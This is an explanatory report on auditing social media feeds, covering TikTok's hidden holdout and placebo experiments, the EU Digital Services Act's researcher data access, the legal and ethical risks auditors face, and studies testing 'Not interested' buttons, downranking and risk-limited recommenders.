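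New York alleges that TikTok repeated these tests during 2023 to learn how the tool affected time on the site and advertising revenue. The state quotes a product manager who objected in an internal chat that the tool was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". It also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok had told users it would reset them.

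TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports a court filing in which TikTok confirmed running tests where part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience". TikTok denied that such tests make the platform less safe for those users. The existence of holdout tests is therefore no longer in dispute, but the claims about placebo controls remain allegations that no court has ruled on.

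The two kinds of test raise different objections. People in the 2022 holdout group had not asked for the safeguard and didn't know it existed, whereas someone who presses a reset button has said what they want and may stop looking for other ways to get it because they think the problem is solved.

### What an auditor would have seen

Suppose an auditor had opened six test accounts in the United States in early 2022, and TikTok had assigned them to the experiment at random like any others. The probability that all n accounts miss a group containing a share s of users is

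P(all miss) = (1 − s)ⁿ

For a 10% group and six accounts, this is 0.9⁶ = 53%. The auditor would more likely than not have seen only feeds with the safeguard on, and could have reported in good faith that TikTok was keeping its December promise. The number of accounts needed grows quickly as the group shrinks:

| Size of the holdout group | Chance that six accounts all miss it | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of reaching it |
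|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 29 |
| 1% | 94% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.4% | 2,995 |

The smaller group that TikTok's own staff recommended would thus protect more users and be much harder for outsiders to find.

Reaching the group isn't the same as recognising it. Suppose accounts with the safeguard have an average exposure share of 25%, accounts without it average 45%, and individual accounts of both kinds typically vary by 10 points around those averages. One account comes out at 45%. If the variation follows a bell curve, an account with the safeguard is only 0.135 times as likely to land there as one without it, but there are nine times as many accounts with it:

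probability that the account is in the holdout group = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135) = 45%

So even an auditor who knew all these numbers couldn't tell which group the account was in, and a real auditor would know none of them. The account's results would look like random variation. An experiment like this could be one reason for the wide range that Xue, Corso and colleagues found among identical accounts, and chance could be another.

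Accounts that had been running since before the change would have given the auditor a better chance of detecting an experiment. If 26 of 29 identical accounts had started to receive fewer clusters of sad videos in early 2022 and three had not, the auditor would have had good reason to suspect one. But a gradual rollout would look the same at first, so the accounts would have had to keep running for weeks to tell the two apart.

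All of this assumes that test accounts can enter the experiment. The senators' question about selection criteria matters because a company might draw its groups only from accounts that existed by a certain date or had enough activity to measure. New test accounts would then have no chance of entering, however many the auditor ran. Histories donated by real users would avoid this problem, but donors don't know which group they were in either.

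To test the placebo controls, an auditor would press the reset button on some accounts, leave identical ones alone and compare the feeds before and after. If 5,000 of a million people who used such a tool got a version that did nothing (both figures are invented), the auditor would need to reset about 600 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one got that version. If New York is right that the working reset wore off, a working version and a placebo might look alike after a few weeks, and an auditor who measured only then would conclude that the tool never worked for anyone.

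An audit in 2022 could still have documented a feed filling up with sad videos. But the auditor would probably have concluded that the safeguard was weak and needed improving, when it may have been working for other accounts and switched off for that one. TikTok already had a safeguard that it could have switched on.

### When a platform can answer auditors differently

An experiment can mislead an auditor by accident, but a company could also recognise an auditor and deliberately behave better towards them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers uncovered the fraud after measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. None of the feed audits described so far caught a platform treating auditors differently, but computer scientists have worked out what an audit can still prove if a platform does.

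*Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) proves that an online service can hide a forbidden reason for any single decision by giving another reason that fits, and the person asking has no way to tell. A nightclub bouncer can do the same by turning someone away because of their skin colour and blaming their shoes. The proof assumes that the person sees only decisions and explanations, never the program. Several explanations might contradict each other, but the chance of catching a contradiction was low in practical settings. A label under a video that says "because you watched similar videos" is therefore weak evidence about why the video appeared.

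In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider an auditor who measures a gap between two groups, such as the difference in how often a system approves men and women. They assume the company must keep the answers it gave the auditor but may change all the others. The paper proves that if the company's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy of choosing questions and inferring the remaining answers can beat random sampling, because the answers to some questions place no limit on the answers to the rest. In the experiments, larger models were harder to audit reliably, and companies commonly use large ones.

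Numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose a platform has 10,000 kinds of user, and an auditor tests 500 at random and finds that 25 of them, or 5%, get a harmful feed. If the company can't tell which 500 the auditor is testing, 5% is a fair estimate for everyone, with a margin of about 2 points. If it can tell, and treats the others differently, the true figure could be anywhere between

25 / 10,000 = 0.25% and (25 + 9,500) / 10,000 = 95.25%

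The sample is informative only if the company treats the tested users the same way it treats everyone else. If it doesn't, a larger sample won't fix the problem until it includes nearly everyone.

Auditors can limit manipulation if they know something that the company doesn't. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues let the auditor compare the company's answers with cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. They show that a public collection of such cases gives little protection, because the company can consult it too. They also derive conditions under which an auditor can detect manipulation when the auditor's knowledge is private, and measure in experiments how much unfairness a company could hide before its answers stop looking plausible. The method transfers only partly to feeds, because there is no correct next video.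 An auditor could still keep a private set of videos that experts have judged to break the platform's rules and check how the platform treats them.

Another cross-check is to compare the data a company gives a regulator through its official interface with what the regulator can collect from the public site. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, an earlier paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023), examines this approach. If the regulator knows how closely the two sources should agree, a larger discrepancy reveals manipulation. If the company has altered 5% of its official answers, comparing 59 randomly chosen answers with the public site gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95%). This works for facts that should match exactly, such as whether a video carries an advertising label. Two feeds never match exactly, so the auditor has to compare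 averages and allow for noise.

Data donation also helps guard against manipulation, because people can donate viewing history from before they decided to join a study, when the company could not have improved their feeds for the auditor's benefit. The company could in principle alter the file it hands over, but screen recordings would expose that.

These theorems describe the worst case. They mostly concern systems that always give the same answer to the same question, whereas a feed changes from hour to hour. They are also not evidence that companies cheat. They are useful because they show what an auditor assumes when generalizing from what the audit accounts saw to what users see.

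### What only inside evidence has shown

The public knows some things about feeds only because someone obtained company records or testimony. In *States probed TikTok for years*, Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported on internal communications that 14 state attorneys general had gathered during an investigation of more than two years. They found that TikTok's own research had confirmed many of the concerns about children's safety. Test accounts could not have shown what the company knew.

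| Subject | From outside | From inside so far |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and trade-offs | Guesses from the order of posts | TikTok's staff weighed safety against the ability to measure daily use; New York alleges that they also tracked advertising revenue |
| Totals across all users | Estimates from samples | 10% of US users, about 15 million people, went without a safeguard |
| Reasons for one person's feed | A list of what the person saw | Staff with the full history traced a feed to searches for sad songs |
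| Inferred traits | Nothing directly | Very little, apart from labels that X lets some users download |

The row on inferred traits has the least in it. Bloomberg's report and New York's allegations cover what TikTok recommended to users and what it switched off, but not whether its systems had classed anyone as depressed. TikTok staff who reconstructed Chase Nasca's feed had access to his searches and viewing history, but they could say only that the songs had probably set off the recommendations. When a system learns its own patterns, even insiders may not be able to give a definite reason for one person's feed.

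Inside evidence also has weaknesses. Lawyers and journalists choose which internal documents to quote, and people write those documents for a purpose. TikTok's staff prepared this one while the company was deciding how to answer a reporter, and according to Bloomberg's article it went to ten teams, including communications and legal response. In the same weeks, a communications employee hoped to speed up the release of a tool for refreshing the feed, to "show progress ahead of the story". The document also describes one user in depth and can't show how typical his feed was of the holdout group.

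Asking the company had not revealed the experiment either. After a hearing in March 2023, members of Congress asked TikTok in writing to list all cases in which such testing had harmed users. The company answered in May that safety was of the utmost importance and that its guidelines applied to everyone, including people in tests. It did not mention the holdout group, which its staff had described two months earlier.

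Inside and outside evidence would be most useful together, and this wouldn't always require much disclosure. Suppose 1,000 American users donate their histories, and the company reveals only which of them were in a 10% holdout group. Because it assigned people at random, the roughly 100 in the group and 900 outside it should have similar tastes on average. If exposure shares vary by 10 points from person to person, researchers could measure the safeguard's effect with a standard error of

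10 × √(1/100 + 1/900) = 1.1 points

That would be enough to detect a reduction of about 3 points most of the time. Without the labels, researchers with the same 1,000 histories would have no reliable way to separate the experiment's effects from differences in what people like to watch.

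## Access to platform data, and the legal and ethical limits on auditors

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, researchers can now apply for internal records of the kind that revealed TikTok's holdout group. The law's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The companies that run them must reduce risks, pay for a yearly audit and give researchers access to data. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Reddit and the games platform Roblox to the services covered by the strictest rules in August 2026.

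### Two routes to a platform's data

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers request public data from the company itself and non-public data through a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the conditions:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups | The same, but only with an affiliation to a research organisation and a promise to publish the results free of charge |
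| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| How long it takes | "Without undue delay", in real time if possible | Up to 80 working days for a decision, then any dispute with the company |

On both routes, researchers must disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or to people's mental well-being. A newspaper would not normally qualify for non-public data, and a campaign group would have to show that research is its main purpose.

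Auditors can use public data to find out what is on a platform, but not what the platform shows to whom. Public data could supply one of the missing baselines for amplification, the share of all posts that are about dieting. Researchers need non-public data to find out how many of those posts reached 14-year-olds.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the rules for access to non-public data, took effect in October 2025. Its examples of what researchers can request include records of what individual users saw and how they responded, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different users. If TikTok had run its 2022 experiment in Europe, researchers could have used such records to measure how much its safeguard helped.

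Researchers could ask for data from a holdout group left over after a launch. A company might argue that this doesn't count because the regulation mentions tests of new features "prior to their deployment", but that phrase comes from a list of examples. Knowing what to ask for is harder. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, which can be incomplete. Researchers may also request data that a catalogue omits, but they can hardly describe an experiment they don't know about.

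An application goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator at home or directly to the one where the platform is based. For most large platforms this is the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which makes the final decision in both cases.
2. The coordinator has 80 working days to reject the application or send the company a formal request. The request sets a deadline and the form of access, which may be a secure computer system that the data never leave.
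3. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Commercial interests can change the form of access but don't automatically justify a refusal.
4. A company that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, which must begin within 20 working days and last no more than 40. The coordinator can decline to take part.

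If both sides use all their time, this adds up to 80 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. The coordinator can extend the first deadline if it gives reasons. The process is too slow for a warning about a new challenge spreading among teenagers, but it could work for a study of last year's feeds.

### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe one of the first decisions. On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The application was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, including data security, independence from commercial interests and the reasons for the amount of data requested.

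The application had even failed to prove that the applicants worked at universities. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator, whose assessment turned out to be a non-binding opinion. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, specifies English or Irish, and their documents were in neither language.

The applicants blame themselves for much of this, and they applied before the regulators had published most of their guidance, so the refusal is weak evidence that regulators are hostile to research. But two of the three had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure and still misjudged how much proof it required. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case brought by their university and involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Small research groups may not have such staff to help them.

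They also warn that the contracts will probably forbid sharing the data outside the team, so other researchers could not recount the results.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. The roundtable was meant to help launch the first requests to platforms, so evidently no researcher had received data by then. The law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Irish regulator had not yet made a request but was expected to make its first soon. Matheson knew of one reported rejection.

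### Paid auditors and the Commission's own experts

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to hire an independent firm once a year to audit whether it is meeting its obligations. The Commission also has its own technical experts at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 as part of its research service. They inspect algorithms, run technical tests for investigations and advise on data access. These groups see different things:

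| Who examines the platform | What they can see | Who pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | What test accounts or donors were shown | Universities, charities, newspapers | Usually the full findings, sometimes the data |
| Researchers with non-public data | The records that a coordinator approves | Mostly research funders | The results, but rarely the data |
| Article 37 auditors | Internal documents, staff and systems | The platform | A report, from which the company may remove confidential details |
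| The Commission's centre | Data, algorithms and explanations that the Commission can demand | The public, and platforms through a yearly supervisory fee | Research papers and guidance, but little of the evidence from open investigations |

Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that platforms could use audits to make their practices look legitimate while avoiding responsibility, which they call "audit-washing". An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, though paid auditors do sometimes contradict their clients. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.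 A company can still decline an auditor's recommendation if it publishes its reasons, and only a regulator can force it to comply.

The yearly reports also don't answer the most important question, which is whether users are safe. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports instead measure companies against the risks named in the law. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but not whether it had missed any. An auditor can confirm that TikTok has a working process for labelling videos without knowing how many unlabelled AI-generated videos a child sees. A few test accounts could help estimate that number, and an auditor with inside access could then find out why the labels were missing.

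### Enforcement against X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission has so far enforced access to public data, where the duty is older. It went furthest against X, which it fined €120 million on 5 December 2025 in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches: a misleading blue checkmark, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to research. X's terms of service banned researchers from scraping public posts, and its official application procedure added further hurdles.

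X has since promised to screen applications faster, provide free access and remove the ban on scraping by eligible researchers from its terms. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the company six months from 16 July 2026, until mid-January 2027, to do this. An external audit will follow. The board of national coordinators had called the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in that audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X has to consider.

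The cases against TikTok and Meta are less advanced. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that both companies were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the companies' procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

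Both companies have settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising in December 2025, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* lists data access among the matters still under investigation. Meta's commitments of 30 November 2026 concern how users report illegal posts and appeal against moderation. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* doesn't mention researchers, so the data access part of Meta's case appears to remain open after more than a year.

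### What auditors risk

Platforms' terms of service typically ban false identities and automated data collection, so most audits with test accounts break them. Platforms usually do no more than ban the accounts, as TikTok did with 20 of those used by Mosnar and colleagues. X's terms of November 2024 go further, setting damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses automatically in a day. An audit the size of *The Looks Trap*, with fewer than 7,000 posts, would fall far below that threshold, but a large scraping project might reach it.

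Two projects that ended in 2021 used no fake accounts. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran a browser extension that volunteers used to record the political adverts Facebook showed them. In August, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. The company said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for public-interest research.

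A few weeks earlier, the German group AlgorithmWatch had shut down a similar project on Instagram. About 1,500 volunteers had donated data from their feeds, and an early analysis suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin. Facebook complained that the project broke its terms and collected data about people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch said it ended the project because it could not risk a lawsuit, while Facebook denied threatening one. The possibility of being sued by a wealthy company may be enough to stop an audit, even if the company never threatens to sue.

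In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group behind *Deadly by Design*, over its research on hate speech, accusing it of illegal scraping and of obtaining data through someone else's login. X wanted compensation for the advertisers it had lost. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published, and X appealed. The ruling gives auditors limited protection because it depended largely on the kind of loss X claimed. A company that asked only for the cost of dealing with the scraping might do better.

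Since late 2025, some of the pressure has come from the US government. In December it announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech. They included the Center's head, Imran Ahmed, two leaders of the German group HateAid, and Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had promoted the DSA. Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. Reuters reported the same month that the State Department had told consular staff to look for work in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety when assessing applicants for skilled-worker visas. These measures target alleged censorship rather than auditing, but a foreign researcher who tests feeds for harmful content could easily worry that they would be applied to auditors too.

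### Protection in the EU, Britain and the United States

EU law gives auditors the most support, because it grants a right to data and the Commission has treated a ban on scraping as a breach. But this support covers public data, and what a feed shows to one account isn't clearly public. X's promise covers scraping, not fake accounts. The field's most common method, a test account posing as a child, therefore has less legal protection than downloading a list of posts. Peers says the case law hasn't settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA in court, so if a platform refuses a researcher access, the researcher may have to rely on a regulator.

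The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows British ministers to create a right to data through regulations, but Britain had no working system by September 2026. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) argues that the need for access has grown as companies have closed their own tools. X withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts, a year later. Boutopoulou works on policy for a publicly funded taskforce on data access, so her conclusion isn't surprising, but she raises a good practical question. Meta has agreed to new protections for American teenagers in a court settlement, and the British government expects similar ones. Without data, independent researchers will struggle to tell whether these protections work. British researchers can't use an Article 40 request to study British children either, because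 the research must concern risks in the EU.

US law provides no general right to platform data, but court rulings have reduced auditors' risk of criminal charges. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper proposed the five audit designs, and other researchers challenged the federal computer crime law because they wanted to test job sites with fake profiles. A court ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under that law, and a Supreme Court decision the next year narrowed the law further. Companies can still sue auditors for breach of contract, and these lawsuits can be expensive.

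### The ethics of posing as a child

Test accounts deceive the platform, just as the matched fake CVs used in studies of hiring discrimination deceive employers. Auditors usually justify the deception on the grounds that the company would otherwise behave differently and that the test does it little harm. In audits of children's feeds, test accounts also avoid the need for real children to watch the content. Solarova and colleagues could find out whether TikTok profiles minors for adverts only because they presented three of their accounts as belonging to minors.

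Test accounts that pose as children deceive other users, who haven't agreed to it. A real teenager might message an account that seems to belong to a lonely 13-year-old, and so might an adult who seeks out such children. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the account private, posting nothing and never answering messages.

Engaging with harmful posts is harder to justify, because the platform may then show them to more people. The accounts in *Deadly by Design* and *The Looks Trap* liked videos about self-harm. If six such accounts watch and like a video that already has 100,000 views and 5,000 likes, its like rate stays at 5.0%. But if TikTok is still testing the video on its first 300 users and 15 have liked it, the six accounts raise the rate from 5% to 6.9% (21 / 306), which could help it reach a larger audience.

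Auditors can reduce the engagement they give harmful videos by not liking them, as Zhou and colleagues did, but watch time is also a signal. Running more accounts improves precision but adds engagement, with 30 accounts contributing five times as much as six. A good compromise is to run many accounts that watch without liking, and to stop once the auditors can answer their question.

Reporting a harmful video would help other users, but it is also strong negative feedback that could change the account's feed, so auditors should normally save their reports until the run is over. They can't wait if someone in a video appears to be in immediate danger, or if they find sexual images of children, which are illegal to keep in most countries, even for research. The Chinese audit found many sexualised images of minors, so auditors may well face this problem in practice. They should set out in the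 audit plan who decides in such cases and what the recorder must not store.

The people who label the videos are also at risk, and at universities they are often students. If a quarter of 6,000 videos are harmful, a person who labels them all watches 1,500 harmful ones. If a language model labels most of the videos and the person checks only 300, the number falls to 75. Watching those is still unpleasant, so labellers should be able to work in short shifts with the sound off, skip a category and leave without losing pay. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might understand dieting videos particularly well but also be harmed most by watching them.

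Platforms reply, with some justification, that their bans on bots and scraping protect users. Automated accounts spread scams and spam, and a company can't tell from the outside which ones belong to auditors. An exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would also be easy to abuse. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for example, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users that an academic had collected through a personality quiz.

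There is a good argument for checking who auditors are, but not for letting the company do it. If auditors had to register their test accounts with TikTok, it could recognise them and show them cleaner feeds. Auditors could instead give a regulator a sealed list of their accounts before the audit starts. The company would receive the list after the audit, and could then check whether the accounts had followed the rules and remove their views and likes from its counts. It might still ban some accounts during the audit, but it could no longer treat everyone who ran them as a fraudster.

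## Testing whether protective measures work

Auditors can test a remedy the same way they look for a problem, by comparing accounts that have the remedy with otherwise identical accounts that don't. This is easiest when the remedy is a button, because the auditor decides on which accounts to press it, and hardest when a platform changes everyone's feed at once.

### Cloned accounts and the "Not interested" button

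Two test accounts that follow the same rule still receive different videos, so their histories differ by the time the auditor tests a button. *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok's phone app, solved this problem by cloning accounts. The researchers recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what an account had watched, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them. To check the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos, then fetched the next 200 videos for each account without watching any. The clones received about as much cooking content as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history did.

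The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. The researchers made four clones. For the next 200 videos, two of them skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
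3. For a final 200 videos, one clone from each pair carried on as before and the other went back to watching the topic.

In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them and 4.75% for clones that used the button. The last share was not significantly different from that in a feed with no history, and it means each clone pressed the button only about ten times in 200 videos. The clones watched each cooking video before pressing the button, so the button evidently outweighed the viewing. This is encouraging for someone who can't help watching dieting videos but wants fewer of them.

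The effect didn't always last, however. The researchers counted a relapse when the clone that returned to the topic received significantly more of it than the clone that carried on:

| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

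These counts are rough. The significance test treated every video as independent, and each relapse result compares only two accounts, so some of the differences may be noise. One would also expect a relapse from a system that responds to renewed interest. The button seems to work as a strong signal but not as a block, and someone recovering from an eating disorder may need a block when they start watching again.

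The study didn't test TikTok's keyword filters or its feed refresh, which New York alleges did nothing for some users. An auditor could test both with cloned accounts, for example by refreshing the feed on half of the clones and comparing them with the rest. But cloning copies only what an account watched in its feed, so it would miss searches like those that probably shaped Chase Nasca's recommendations.

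### Controls on YouTube, Reddit and X

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, compared more kinds of user control. In August 2022, 139 accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics and then repeated a single action 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten homepage recommendations before and after the repetitions.

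| Repeated action | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Refresh the page only (control) | +32% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% |
| Dislike a video watched earlier | −45% |
| Delete a video from the watch history | −77% |
| Press "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike a recommended video | −30% |

The topic's share rose to 132% of its original level in the control accounts, so the user controls worked better than the before-and-after figures suggest. "Not interested" cut the share to 12% of its original level, about an eleventh of the level in the control accounts. The channel button kept blocked channels almost entirely off the homepage, but other channels on the same topic took their place.

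None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a playing video. Those recommendations probably depend more on the current video, which fits Chandio and colleagues' finding about starting videos. A user could therefore clear dieting videos from the homepage and still see more of them beside the first dieting video they open.

A control also helps only people who know about it. In Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults, 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. People who had used the buttons rated the channel button as more effective, contrary to the audit. This may be because users notice a missing channel more easily than a topic that appears less often.

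Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, tested positive signals, such as likes and subscriptions, on three platforms. Their results don't measure how well negative controls work, but they suggest which actions would be worth undoing. On YouTube, liking five videos on a topic raised its share of the homepage by about 21 percentage points and opening them raised it by 17, while subscribing to five creators added only 4. On Reddit, joining five communities added 22 points and no other action added more than about 4. No action on X added more than 3 points on average. Someone trying to avoid dieting content might therefore benefit most from leaving communities on Reddit and deleting videos from their YouTube watch history. Liu and colleagues' result supports the advice about YouTube, but none of these experiments tested leaving a community, and removing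 a signal may not undo its effect.

### Downranking and replacing harmful recommendations

Buttons require the user to act every time. A program on the user's own device could instead rearrange the feed automatically. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak tested this with simulated users who received real YouTube recommendations (*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, 2026).

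Each account first watched about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful. It then went through 30 rounds. In each round, a language model fine-tuned for the task estimated from the title and description how likely each recommended video was to contain hate, sexual content or physical harm, a category that includes self-harm and the promotion of eating disorders. Under downranking, the program moved the riskiest videos to the bottom of the list. Under replacement, it swapped every video with a risk score of at least 0.8 for a random harmless one. The simulated user then picked a video by its position alone:

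P(position i) = 0.9^(i−1) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(k−1))

where k is the length of the list. In a list of ten, the top video has a 15.4% chance and the bottom one 5.9%, so downranking makes a harmful video less likely to be watched but far from impossible to reach. YouTube used each choice to make its next recommendations.

With 1,000 accounts for each combination of history, treatment and page, these were the harmful shares after 30 rounds:

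| Where YouTube recommended the videos | No change | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 8.48% | 8.13% | 7.00% |
| Queue beside a playing video | 0.93% | 0.84% | 0.64% |

Downranking reduced the homepage share by about 17%. These figures describe YouTube's recommendations before the program rearranged them, so they show how far the changes retrained YouTube, not what the user saw. With replacement, a user would have seen no flagged videos, but with downranking they could still have scrolled down to them. Downranking looks better for retraining the recommender, but replacement may be safer for someone who shouldn't see self-harm videos.

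Even this modest effect calls for caution. Neither method had a significant effect on any single category of harm, so the study offers little evidence about self-harm. In testing, the classifier missed 9 of 280 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 22 of 280 harmless ones, or 7.9%. If false alarms were that common on the homepage, they could account for most of the 8.48%. The false-alarm rate must have been much lower in the queue, where the classifier flagged under 1% of videos, but nobody checked it on the homepage.

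The simulated users also had no preferences, whereas a real boy might scroll until he finds a looksmaxxing video. That would undo much of the downranking, and his choice would lead YouTube to recommend more such videos. Without user preferences, the experiment also could not measure how much less the changed feed suits the user.

### Recommenders that promise a limit

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, did measure that cost, for a recommender that keeps unwanted videos below a chosen limit. The system removes every candidate whose score falls below a threshold λ, and a higher threshold removes more. To set it, the company looks at a calibration set, a group of users whose reactions it already has on record, and chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

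n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of users in the calibration set, R̂(λ) is the average share of unwanted videos in their recommendations at that threshold, B is the largest share possible (1, or 100%), and α is the limit. In words, the rule adds one imaginary user whose recommendations are all unwanted, and the average must stay within the limit even then. With 999 users and a limit of 5%:

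0.999 × R̂ + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so R̂ ≤ 0.049 / 0.999 = 4.9%

The measured share must therefore stay slightly below the guaranteed maximum, and the safety margin grows as the calibration set shrinks. A 5% guarantee with 19 users would require a measured share of zero, and with fewer users it would be impossible. The guarantee holds for any ranking model, but it assumes that future users resemble those in the calibration set.

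In tests on records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou (also called Kwai), the system met its targets. Simply removing videos left some lists short and sharply lowered their quality, measured by how well they put the videos a user would watch longest at the top. Filling the gaps with videos the user had already seen and not flagged reduced this loss, but both versions still left out more of the new videos that users would have wanted. The repeats were also risky, because some people flag a video only when they see it again. The limit failed when the system could repeat any unflagged video, but held when it repeated only those the user had not skipped immediately the first time.

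The main weakness for vulnerable users is that "unwanted" covers only videos that the user flags. Even among Kuaishou users who had flagged something, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. A girl with anorexia who watches fasting diaries every evening and never flags one would count as having no unwanted content. A company could instead apply the rule to the share of videos that experts judge to promote eating disorders, as long as a stricter threshold never raised that share.

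A shared threshold also lets a few users affect everyone else. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) simulated a group of about 40 people, 1% of the calibration users, who agreed to flag the videos that the system rated safest. To maintain its guarantee, the system had to filter everyone's recommendations more strictly, which cut their quality for other users by up to 20%. In the worst case, about 80% of the recommended videos were repeats.

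That attack requires knowledge of the system's internal risk scores. Simpler attacks, such as flagging the most-liked videos, generally did less damage. The attackers also couldn't single out a topic for removal. Giving each user a separate threshold prevented most of the harm, because people's flags then affected only their own recommendations. But setting a personal limit of 5% requires at least 19 past observations of that user, which a child who has just joined doesn't have.

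### When a good average hides a bad feed

A limit on the average does not protect each person. Suppose that 99% of users have a harmful share of 4% and the other 1% see nothing but harmful videos:

0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 100% = 4.96%

The average is within the 5% limit, even though one user in a hundred has the worst possible feed. With 999 calibration users, the measured share can be at most 4.9%, so this average would narrowly fail the test. With 9,999 users, the maximum rises to 4.99% and the same average would pass. A larger calibration set makes the guarantee about the average more precise but doesn't give the 1% any more protection.

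The company could apply the limit separately to a vulnerable group. This is simple for children who give their real age, but for people with an eating disorder the company would first have to infer who has one. Another option is to limit the extremes, for example by requiring that no more than one account in 1,000 has a harmful share above 20%. This needs no health data, and the company could check it from its own records. An outside auditor would need about 3,000 randomly chosen accounts, none of them above 20%, to be 95% confident that the company had met this target.

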